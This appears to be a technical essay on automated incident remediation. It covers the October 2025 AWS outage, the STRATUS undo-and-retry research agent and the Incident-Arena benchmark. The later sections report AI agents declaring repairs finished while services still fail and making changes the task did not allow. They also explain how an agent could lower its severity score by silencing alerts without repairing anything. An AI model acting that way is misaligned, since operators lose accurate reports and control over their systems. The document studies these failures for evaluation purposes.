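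Reddit's software switched databases automatically. When the main database seemed to be down, a bug made the software save new posts to a backup. The backup held the only copy of some of these posts, so rebuilding it erased them. The engineers first blamed overloaded disks and bought better hardware. They found the bug only months later, when the main database briefly went offline during maintenance. A note reading "main database unavailable; now writing to backup 2" would probably have saved the posts. An agent's note should also list any command that timed out, since the command may have taken effect.

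The agent should give its evidence for each hypothesis it rejects. In Pinto's database incidents, the agent often began with a wrong diagnosis, and an engineer who reads only "not the database" can't tell how far to trust that conclusion. The agent should also say what it hasn't checked. It is better to put the observations first and the agent's preferred explanation last, because research cited in Laura Nolan's slides for a 2023 USENIX conference shows that a specific recommendation makes people less able to come up with other explanations.

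The handoff should cover undo on a separate line because replacing something doesn't always restore it. Reddit could launch new cache servers within minutes, but the cached data was gone. The agent should also mention anything that would prevent an undo, such as a database change due at 16:00 that the old release can't work with.

Control should pass when the engineer accepts it. If the agent stops as soon as it sends the page, nobody is looking after the service until an engineer answers. If the agent carries on freely, it may change the system while the engineer is trying to understand it. The example avoids both problems by allowing the agent one restart at a stated time. Similarly, Nash's requirements for automation that works well with people include making its status and intentions obvious and letting people direct it.

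If the engineer later gives control back to the agent, that handoff should be just as explicit. By then the agent's information about the system is out of date. Before doing anything else, it should read the engineer's changes and check the system again, starting with whether the agent's sources of information are still the right ones.

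## The October 2025 AWS outage and the automation that prolonged it

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage disrupted AWS's largest region, a group of data centers in Northern Virginia, for about fourteen and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three main failures, each of which helped cause the next. In all three, automation meant to keep a service running kept repeating an action that no longer helped. AWS's account mentions no language-model agent in either the systems that failed or the repair.

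| What failed | Began (Pacific time) | What engineers did | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address records | 11:48 p.m. | Restored the records by hand by 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| The manager of EC2's physical servers | 2:25 a.m. | Throttled work and began restarts at 4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min |
| Load-balancer health checks | 5:30 a.m. | Disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. | 4 h 6 min |

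### A freshness check that went stale

DynamoDB spreads its traffic over hundreds of load balancers in each region. Customers' programs find one through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that sets how much traffic each load balancer should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate availability zones (groups of one or more data centers) and apply the plans to Route 53, AWS's DNS service. All three do the same work, so updates can continue if one fails.

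Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's various addresses in turn. Each address has a lock, and if another Enactor holds it, the Enactor waits and tries again. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribed a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, who explained that lock failures normally fall evenly on the three Enactors. That night, one Enactor failed several times in a row and fell far behind. With plan numbers like those in Howard's illustration, the sequence was:

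1. Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use and starts to apply it.
2. A keeps failing to get a lock. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every address and starts to delete very old plans.
4. A gets the lock at last and writes plan 110 over plan 145 at the region's main address.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main address now has no records behind it.

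A's check was correct when A made it. Each retry then added to the delay between the check and the write.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified model of the system with two Enactors and reproduced the fault using a program that tries every possible order of steps. The fault disappeared when Younas combined the relevant steps into one that could not be interrupted. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) also found that the fault depended on the steps being separate. Its first version treated an Enactor's whole job as one step and could not produce the fault, which appeared only after the author split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

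Checking again before every retry would have helped, but another Enactor could still have written a newer plan just after the check. Making the write itself conditional is safer, and the Enactors' lock already worked this way. Each update began by deleting the lock record in the exact form the Enactor expected, and if the record had changed, Route 53 rejected the whole update. A similar condition on the current plan number would presumably have stopped plan 110.

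A remediation agent can run into this problem whenever it waits for a lock, a slow tool or an engineer's approval. Suppose an agent finds at 14:00 that release 82 of checkout is leaking connections, and asks to go back one release. At 14:20 an engineer deploys a fix as release 83, and at 14:25 a colleague approves the agent's request. Going back one release would now restore release 82 and its leak. A command to replace release 82 with 81 only if 82 is still running would be safe.

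### Why the automation couldn't repair the empty record

A bad plan would normally have been replaced quickly, because the Enactors constantly install new ones. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could roll back, and Route 53 accepted both changes or neither. With the active plan gone, the software had nothing to point to and couldn't handle that case, so none of the Enactors could install a new plan.

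A monitor that only counted DNS errors would have missed the fault, because Route 53 was working normally and successfully answered each request with an empty list of addresses. AWS's support console had a similar weakness. It was built to bypass an account-data service that failed to respond, but that night the service responded with invalid data, and customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m. In 2015, AWS had discovered some lingering errors only through support cases.

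The region's main address should never be empty, so a single empty answer from Route 53 is a good escalation trigger. A limit on the age of plans could have prevented the failure. An Enactor could drop any plan more than, say, ten versions old and fetch the latest one. Dropping a plan would do little harm, since the other two Enactors are doing the same work.

AWS had an alarm that pointed directly at the cause, but it went off among hundreds of others, and Howard said the team took 15 minutes to sort through them. A responder interviewed by Gergely (2025) in *How AWS deals with a major outage* described another source of delay. A small network fault had started seconds before the DNS failure. An automated triage system reported both problems at 11:54 p.m., and the team concentrated on the network because a network fault often explains trouble in the services that depend on it. They didn't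 realize until 12:26 a.m. that something bigger was wrong.

The fix was still slow after the team found the cause, even though seven DynamoDB engineers joined the call, including some who had built the Enactor. The team had never needed to overwrite these records by hand, and many of its repair tools relied on the Enactor. This resembles Bainbridge's worry about lost practice, except that these engineers had never had the practice.

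By 1:15 a.m., AWS engineers had partly fixed the problem by forcing the correct addresses into DNS on an internal AWS network, which brought back several services and some of the tools they needed. Then they stopped the automation so it couldn't interfere, deleted the broken record and created one that pointed to a backup plan. DynamoDB's records were correct by 2:25 a.m., although some customers' systems had stored the empty answer and couldn't connect for up to 15 more minutes.

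### The server manager's growing queue

DynamoDB's recovery set off the next failure. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a manager program that holds a lease on each physical server and keeps it by checking the server every few minutes. EC2 starts new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m., though virtual machines that were already running kept working. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the manager had to set up a huge number of leases at once.

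AWS gives no figures, but suppose 60,000 servers need a lease, the manager can process 50 a second, and each attempt expires after five minutes. The manager handles the first 15,000 in time. By then the other 45,000 attempts have expired. If the manager spends as long on each expired attempt as on a live one before putting the server back in the queue, clearing them takes 15 minutes, and by then the new attempts have expired too. The manager is running at full capacity, but the number of leases has stopped rising. The retry storms of 2015 kept DynamoDB overloaded in much the same way.

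The manager checked whether each attempt had finished in time, so a failed attempt could mean either a broken server or a long queue, and retrying makes a long queue worse. The total number of leases is more informative. If it hasn't risen after several minutes of full activity, the manager should stop adding work and page an engineer.

The age of the work is another useful trigger. Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes measuring how long each item has waited when the system first attempts it. The measure excludes retries, so a few items that keep failing don't distort it. In the example, the wait reaches five minutes at 2:30 a.m., and any attempt that has waited longer is bound to fail. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists two related common mistakes, not measuring the age of queued messages and keeping messages that are no longer worth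 processing.

EC2's engineers had no established procedure for this failure and worked carefully to avoid making it worse. They tried several other steps before throttling incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarting some of the manager's machines. These restarts emptied the queues that were keeping the manager stuck, whereas restarting checkout only postponed its leak. By 5:28, the manager had a lease on every server.

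The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to virtual machines. From 6:21, customers could launch new machines, but the machines had to wait for a working network connection. These delays returned to normal at 10:36. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, a system that stops processing for an hour needs double its capacity to clear the backlog in the next hour. With only 20% spare capacity, it would need five hours. An agent that tested a new virtual machine at 6:30 could easily have decided that the lease repair had failed and restarted the manager again.

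### Health checks that kept changing their result

AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads incoming connections across a customer's machines. It regularly tests its own equipment and those machines, and removes any that fail from DNS. From 5:30 a.m., the health-check system was using new virtual machines whose network settings had not fully arrived. Healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its tests, so the load balancer kept removing and restoring capacity.

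The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. This triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole availability zone out of service for a load balancer. Some customers' remaining machines couldn't handle all the traffic, so those customers had more connection errors.

The health checks measured whether a test got through, which depended on the network as well as on the machine. From 7:04, other automation responded to failed checks by terminating machines that ran parts of Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand. New machines were still hard to launch, so Lambda ran short of capacity. Reddit's autoscaler had similarly terminated healthy servers because of a fault in its source of information.

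Alternating health check results can also keep an alarm from firing. Cloudsoft's *consequences of bad health checks in aws application load balancer* describes an application whose database was so overloaded that health checks timed out. The load balancer took the application servers out of service, which removed the load on the database. The checks then passed, traffic returned, and the cycle started again. The alarm was set to page someone after 15 minutes of downtime, but each cycle was shorter than that, so nobody was paged.

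Counting how often a machine's test result changes is better. If a load balancer tests each machine every 30 seconds, a crash changes the result once, while a machine that alternates between passing and failing on every test produces about 20 changes in ten minutes. Four changes in ten minutes might be a reasonable trigger for ignoring that machine's results and telling an engineer.

AWS's monitoring detected the load-balancer problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after it began. Engineers disabled automatic failover 2 hours and 44 minutes later, which put all healthy capacity back into service and ended the extra errors.

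### Limits on how much capacity automation can remove

After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Suppose a load balancer receives 180 requests a second and uses three zones that can each handle 100. It can lose one zone, since the other two can handle 200. If it loses two, the last zone gets nearly double what it can handle. With a limit of one zone, the load balancer would keep using a second zone even if that zone also failed its health checks.

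If the tests are wrong, the limit prevents an overload. If they are right and the second zone has failed, half of the requests still go to that zone, so 90 a second fail. Without the limit, the last zone would have to turn away at least 80 a second, so in this example the limit causes at most 10 more failures a second.

AWS already had some protection for when every target fails its health checks. If every record looks unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and returns an address anyway. By default, AWS's load balancers start ignoring health checks only when no healthy target is left. Customers can set a higher threshold, but with the default, one zone that still passes is enough to keep the other two out of service.

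A remediation agent should have a minimum number of servers it must leave running as well as a limit on how fast it can remove them, because a tool that removes 10% of the original servers every hour will have removed them all in ten hours. AWS adopted both limits after a 2017 outage of its storage service, S3. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer following an established playbook mistyped part of a command and removed too many servers. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) quotes AWS as saying it then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to keep every subsystem at or above its required minimum.

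AWS's other remedies deal with the earlier failures. It promised to fix the fault in the Enactors and add protection against incorrect plans. For EC2, it planned to test how the server manager recovers and to throttle the network-settings system based on the length of the queue. The throttle should slow the system's intake before the backlog becomes unmanageable, without waiting for an engineer to notice.

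### Switching automation off during an incident

By 5:38 a.m., engineers had turned off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region, since the same fault could have occurred in any of them. The pause did little harm because the existing records kept working and DynamoDB normally adds capacity well before it needs it.

Stopping the Enactors was safe in the other regions because their records were correct. In Northern Virginia, stopping them would only have preserved the empty record, so the engineers also had to replace it. Whether an agent can safely stop when it is unsure also depends on whether the system is working. If checkout is working, stopping gives people time to think, but if checkout is down, stopping without a handoff prolongs the outage.

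Disabling the load balancers' failover was riskier, because they could no longer respond automatically to a real zone failure. But engineers knew by the time they disabled it that healthy machines were failing the tests, so leaving failover on was doing definite harm, while a separate zone failure was only a possibility. They waited for EC2 to recover before turning failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

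The DynamoDB team was slower to turn its automation back on. It fixed and validated the code by 22 October, deployed the fix to one region by the 24th, and had the automation running worldwide by the 28th.

### Was the automation to blame?

There is a good case that automation contributed to the October 2025 AWS outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* argues that automation removes common failures but makes a system more complicated, which introduces rarer and sometimes much worse ones. A later post, Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), lists five mechanisms that interacted in the DNS failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. All five were meant to make DynamoDB more reliable. The new limit on load balancers is also automation, and could fail in some new way.

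However, DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records to manage its load balancers in each region, and these records must change frequently as machines fail and traffic moves. People couldn't keep up by hand, and they make large mistakes too, as in the S3 outage. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. That amounts to about 14 hours of downtime in the one year and 22 hours over the five, and this outage accounts for most of both. The figures don't measure how much downtime there would have been without the automation, but AWS was very reliable most of the time.

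The week-long pause complicates this defense a little, because DynamoDB managed for days without its DNS automation, though it needs it in the long run. It is therefore reasonable to expect automation at this scale to stop when something looks badly wrong, at least where the existing state is good. AWS is more open to criticism for lacking suitable stopping conditions than for using automation.

Better testing would also have helped, though perhaps less than it seems. After the outage, the DynamoDB team built a mathematical model of the DNS system and found that the original design was correct. Later code changes had introduced the fault, so a model built at the start would not have caught it unless the team had kept comparing it with the code. Amazon Q, an AI assistant, helped the team make that comparison and search the logs, where it picked out a failure at 11:49:33 p.m. That failure was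 an effect of the deleted plan, not the cause, but finding it still narrowed the engineers' search.

Howard also questioned whether the automation needed to act so often. Most new plans added capacity or made routine shifts in traffic, changes that could have taken hours. With fewer plans, the delayed Enactor's plan would not have become so old, and the fault would have stayed hidden. Engineers could send routine changes through a slow path and reserve a fast path for emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a failing zone. But the fast path would then get little use, and engineers might not discover it was broken until they needed it.

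## STRATUS: an agent that undoes a failed repair before trying again

A failed repair can leave a system worse off, and the next attempt then starts from that worse state. STRATUS, a research agent for services that run on Kubernetes, undoes a failed repair before it tries another. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the agent on benchmarks that inject faults into small applications.

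STRATUS splits the work among four agents, which detect failures, diagnose them, carry out repairs and undo the repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the system but can't change it. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure.

### How STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule transactional no-regression. It adapts the database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. For each repair plan, STRATUS does the following:

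1. Take a lock, so that none of its other agents can change the system.
2. Save a checkpoint of the current state.
3. Run the plan, which can have at most 20 commands.
4. Measure how severe the failure is now.
5. Commit the plan (keep its changes) if the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint. If it is higher, or the whole system has crashed, undo the plan.

The severity of a state *s* is

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

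where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about, say, response times) and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, for example, a system with four alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

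One of the paper's example plans starts at a severity of 12. It stops new work from going to a machine, moves the machine's programs elsewhere and adjusts the number of copies. Severity rises to 18 along the way but ends at 9, so STRATUS commits the plan. Another plan starts at 15. It shuts down every copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the plan and severity returns to 15.

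STRATUS saves on a stack the old state of each resource it changes. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states in reverse order. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because it continually adjusts the system to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough. STRATUS also blocks some destructive commands and makes others recoverable, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

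The limit of 20 commands came from tests in which success leveled off after about 15 steps. It is therefore based on how many commands the agent needs, not how much damage 20 commands could do.

Even after committing a plan, STRATUS stops only when the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed and all components look healthy. In one test, every component looked healthy but 115 of 117 requests failed. STRATUS kept investigating, found that a service was running the wrong program file, and fixed it.

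### Retrying with and without undo

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. One version made a single attempt. Another retried from the state the last attempt had left. The full version returned to the original state before each retry, with at most nine retries. The times and costs below are averages over all 13 problems, including the unsolved ones.

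| Version | Problems solved | Time per problem | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 1.2 min | $0.16 | $1.06 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 min | $0.93 | $4.03 |
| Undo before each retry | 9 of 13 | 13.5 min | $0.88 | $1.27 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt and took 17 times as long. Adding undo solved six more problems and was faster and slightly cheaper. This is the most direct evidence that a remediation agent should undo a failed repair before it retries.

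The comparison covers only 13 problems. If undo made no difference, a gap as wide as 9 against 3 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The comparison also used the setting at which the full version did best, where the model's output is as predictable as possible. At four more random settings, the full version solved between 33% and 56% of the problems.

The model was an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now very old. A stronger model should find the right repair sooner and clean up its own mistakes better, so undo might help it less.

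STRATUS solved six problems in under four minutes each. The other seven each took more than ten minutes, and it solved only three of them. With so few problems the evidence is weak, but a long run seems to be a reason to page someone while the agent keeps trying.

Undo made no difference on a second benchmark, ITBench, where STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair problems when it could retry, with or without undo, and 2 in a single attempt. In eight problems, restarting the failing programs was enough, because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognize the restarted copies and left them alone. Restarting wouldn't have fixed a real configuration error or broken disk. Many of the agent's other mistakes, such as asking for a program version that didn't exist, were easy to spot and correct on the next attempt. Undo probably matters most when a failed attempt does damage that the agent wouldn't notice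 or know how to reverse.

### STRATUS with a newer model

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) reran STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these researchers had also worked on the original system. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they credit to its undo-and-retry mechanism. But they didn't repeat the earlier comparison with a version of STRATUS that couldn't undo. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model, repaired 75.6% without STRATUS's transactions.

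When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, such as other programs briefly crashing, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. STRATUS often ran out of time in these runs. Without disturbances, Claude Code also led by 74.4% to 59.0% on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, including disk errors and metastable failures. The two agents differ in many ways, so these results don't show that undo is useless, but they make it hard to argue that a modern agent needs undo to succeed. The better argument for undo is that some attempts will fail anyway, and somebody has to deal with the changes they leave behind.

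Without disturbances, STRATUS averaged 1.88 attempts when its initial diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong, so the number of attempts was some indication of a wrong diagnosis. In the more realistic setting, with disturbances, the averages were 1.55 and 1.61, so a handoff rule based only on the number of attempts would have missed most wrong diagnoses.

### What the guarantee leaves out

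Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting value, except while a plan is running. The proof assumes that a committed plan can't raise severity, that undoing a plan restores its earlier value, and that reading the system doesn't change it. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

Customers still use the service while a plan is running. Suppose the faulty-version plan spends two minutes at a severity of 24 and three minutes at 30, and that severity would have stayed at 15 if the agent had done nothing. The extra harm is 2 × 9 + 3 × 15 = 63 severity-minutes. Ten such attempts add 630, as much as another 42 minutes of the original incident, even though STRATUS undoes every one. An agent therefore needs a limit on the total harm from its attempts, as well as a check at the end of each.

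The system also changes by itself. Suppose the leaking checkout service has 20 stuck connections at the checkpoint and the agent spends ten minutes on a plan that fails. Undo can restore every setting, but by then 30 connections are stuck, so severity can rise even if the agent did nothing wrong. Severity can also fall during a useless repair because traffic drops, and the agent then commits the repair.

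The lock covers only STRATUS's own agents. It wouldn't have stopped Puppet from restarting Reddit's autoscaler, and it doesn't stop an engineer from changing a setting halfway through a plan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't handle several writers at once.

The severity score is perhaps the weakest part, because the agent can lower it without repairing anything. In the example with a severity of 12, silencing one of the four alerts lowers it to 11, and STRATUS would commit the change. The final checks on requests and components might keep the incident open, but the alert would stay silenced. With the same weights, a plan that clears three alerts but breaks one more service-level agreement also lowers the score by 1. The score doesn't measure some kinds of damage, such as a deleted backup.

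At a minimum, the agent shouldn't be able to change the alerts that determine its score. It would also be safer to require that no category gets worse, and to hand off to a human when one improves while another worsens.

The commit rule can, however, keep partial progress that always returning to the original state would discard, such as the raised memory limit in one of Pinto's database incidents.

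### Repairs that can't be undone

The guarantee also depends on perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for anything outside the system. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The agent must have a full record of the old state and the authority to write it back, and nobody outside the system can have seen or acted on the change.

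Even then, undo can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it, and the agent then restored its saved copy, which erased the other person's edit every time. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but a check against the checkpoint would have passed because the database looked exactly as it had at the start.

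A safer undo reverses only what the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed it since. This worked in the file tests when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file alone for a person to sort out. A remediation agent could hand off to a human when it finds such a conflict, since it means someone else is already working on the same part of the system.

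Waghmare and Sufi also sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here apply the classes to repairs.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read the logs | Act |
| Restorable | Change an internal setting after saving the old value | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable at a known cost | Rent ten extra servers, then release them | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
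| Hard to recover | Shut down a service or change who has access | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email customers | Never act autonomously |

This policy would be too strict for many remediation agents. The "hard to recover" class includes changes to a service's availability, so an agent would have to ask before an ordinary restart. Teams can move an action to a lower class if they record a reason, and restarting a service that is already down is a good candidate.

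The classes are also hard to apply consistently. One author reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and agreed with the existing class for only 75. The author put nearly all the others in a more restrictive class. The right class often depends on the situation. For example, restarting a program loses its work queue if the queue is kept in memory, but may lose nothing if the queue is saved to disk.

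Irreversible actions limit retrying because the next attempt can't start from the original state, and the agent may repeat those actions. Suppose a bug has charged 300 customers twice. An agent refunds them and then restarts the payment service, but the restart fails. If undo resets the agent's memory along with the system, the agent has no record of the refunds and may send them again.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions that the undo does not erase. When the agent tries to repeat an action, a language model compares the new request with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the requests are equivalent, ACRFence returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the amount or recipient has changed, it blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. *DART* (2026) instead rejects any rollback that would cross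 a forbidden irreversible effect or invalidate later committed work.

These protections don't seem common yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and undoing effects outside the agent is rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

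A practical rule is to leave irreversible steps until last. In the refund example, the agent should restart the payment service and check that it works, then ask a person to approve the refunds.

### What the next attempt should remember

Undo should restore the system without erasing what the agent learned. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, using a set of simulated science tasks called ScienceWorld. The agent solved 76.8% of the tasks when it could both return to an earlier state and keep its lessons, compared with 69.4% when it could only return and 70.5% when it could only keep lessons.

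Undoing changes can also make an agent perform worse. An agent using an older rollback method solved 53.5% of the same tasks with the same model, while an agent with no recovery method solved 67.9%. The older method rolled back about three times per task, compared with 0.9 for Yu and colleagues' method, so it may have thrown away a lot of useful work.

The agent has to distinguish lessons from facts that are no longer true. Suppose it doubles the checkout service's connection pool to 120, the service fails after two hours instead of one, and the agent undoes the change. "The pool has 120 connections" is now false, but "doubling the pool doubled the time to failure" is still useful because it suggests a steady leak. Yu and colleagues keep such lessons in a separate memory that leaves out the current state, which the agent reads again from the restored system. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly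 restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts.

The next attempt also benefits from knowing why the last one failed, although more detail isn't always better. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied 55 runs in which an agent had given a wrong answer. Simple checks had caught the errors, for example by adding up the figures the agent had received and comparing the sum with its stated total. Dubey rolled each run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it try again with different kinds of feedback:

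| Feedback after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None, just another try | 16% |
| An instruction to check the work again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check's finding, with the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Some retries succeed by luck, so the 16% is the baseline. Naming the failed check recovered nearly three times as many runs, and it was the only kind of feedback whose advantage over the baseline remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several kinds at once. Its advantage over the general instruction (45% against 36%) is much less certain, because it amounts to only about five runs. Including the values didn't help more, even though nearly half of those hints contained the correct answer.

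The experiment used small models and didn't involve repairing services, so the percentages won't carry over, but the approach probably will. After a failed rollback of checkout, "the connection count is still rising" is a better prompt for the next attempt than "the repair failed", and it takes almost no effort to provide.

Feedback doesn't help if the agent's tools are broken. In Dubey's other tests, an agent that retried with a faulty tool got the same bad result. An agent whose repair commands or measurements are unreliable should hand off to a human without using up its remaining attempts.

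## Incident-Arena: how agents judge that an incident is over

A repair can pass all of STRATUS's final checks and still fail ten minutes later or be lost when the service restarts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' repairs last and whether agents can tell when they have finished.

### How Incident-Arena grades a repair

Incident-Arena is a benchmark of 20 tasks, each with one to three faults in a running application. Thirteen tasks use a chat service modelled on Slack, six use a business-management program and one uses an online shop. In one task, messages are slow to send and stall every minute because a pool of database connections is too small and a maintenance job runs at the wrong time.

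Each trial starts with a fresh copy of the application under simulated traffic. The agent has an hour and can read logs and measurements, but it can make only a narrow range of changes. When it declares the repair complete or runs out of time, the researchers stop it and watch the application under continuing traffic for 180 seconds. This is a soak period, a wait under normal load before anyone declares success.

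A repair has to pass two gates. The outcome gate checks that response times, error rates and the share of successful requests stay close to those of the healthy application. The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. Both gates use fixed rules rather than a language model judge. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

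The gates catch different problems. Of the 3,000 trials, 1,139 passed both gates, 625 failed both, and 1,236 passed only one. A benchmark with only one of the gates would have counted many of those 1,236 as successes.

The agents couldn't see the checks, so they may have failed some trials for breaking a rule they couldn't have known. Fu and colleagues used other agents to search for unfair tasks, which should have removed the worst cases.

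### What other benchmarks accept as a repair

Most benchmarks for repair agents ask for less:

| Benchmark | A repair passes if | Soak period | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert clears | No | No |
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | No | No |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No fixed period | No |
| InfraBench | It passes the task's own checks | On some tasks | On some tasks |
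| Incident-Arena | It passes both gates | 180 seconds | Restart or repeated trigger |

An alert can clear without a repair. STRATUS solved eight of ITBench's problems this way, using only restarts. A service can also be up, as AIOpsLab requires, but still be slow or return wrong data. SREGym uses a stricter check, based on the application itself rather than alerts, which includes the share of user requests that succeed. Clark and colleagues add that after a metastable failure, a check has to keep running to distinguish recovery from relapse.

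*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the work closest to Incident-Arena, gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. Each set of checks covered different tasks, so the figures don't track the same repairs through three stages. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks.

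One of those two tasks reproduces an incident at a university computing center. A rebuilt server's new identity didn't match the one on record, so clients couldn't fetch data. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved", although the old identity was still on record. Others corrected the record but cut off another server. The best attempts let clients fetch data again but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one attempt in 54 removed the marker.

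The cleanup figure may be low partly because Gao and colleagues deliberately included operating rules that benchmark prompts seldom spell out. Still, an incident left open on record can mislead the next person who looks at it.

### Right repairs that still failed

Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available reasoning setting, running each task three times per setting. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials according to the paper's summary, but other parts of the paper give the top score as 65% and 60%. Across all its settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the lowest-scoring model passed 26%. Even GPT-6 Astra had only an estimated 41% chance of passing the same task three times in a row.

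The agents usually found the right approach early, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to make the first correct action. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records (55%), the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of these trials passed and the other 672 failed. When the agent missed at least one step, it passed 5.5% of the time.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
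| The original fault or its damage remained | 809 |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task didn't allow | 448 |
| The agent never declared the repair complete | 317 |

One trial can appear in several rows. The paper counts 1,948 failures, about 90 more than its pass figures imply, so small differences between the rows mean little.

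In tasks with more than one fault, agents often stopped after fixing part of the problem. They carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials and declared the job complete in 549 of those. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Fixing one of two faults usually improves the measurements, so an agent can easily conclude that the system has recovered.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is not knowing when to stop, but their data support a weaker version of this claim. Among the failures with usable records, about 1,260 lacked at least one step of the reference repair, nearly twice as many as included every step. Agents declared many of these incomplete repairs finished, though, so in those cases they also misjudged whether the incident was over.

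For the eight models with five reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Each successful trial therefore cost about $3.70 at the lowest setting and $7.70 at the highest. With only 20 tasks, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 14. Extra reasoning may help more on complicated incidents, since the pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell by 3.1 points on the rest.

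### Stopping too soon and waiting too long

Two of the findings seem to conflict. Of the 672 trials that failed despite a full repair, 340 failed only because the service was outside its limits during the soak period, which suggests that the agents stopped too soon. But agents that took longer to declare success after the full repair passed less often:

| After the full repair, the agent | Trials | Passed |
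|---|---|---|
| Declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared success in 2–10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
| Made no further changes | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |

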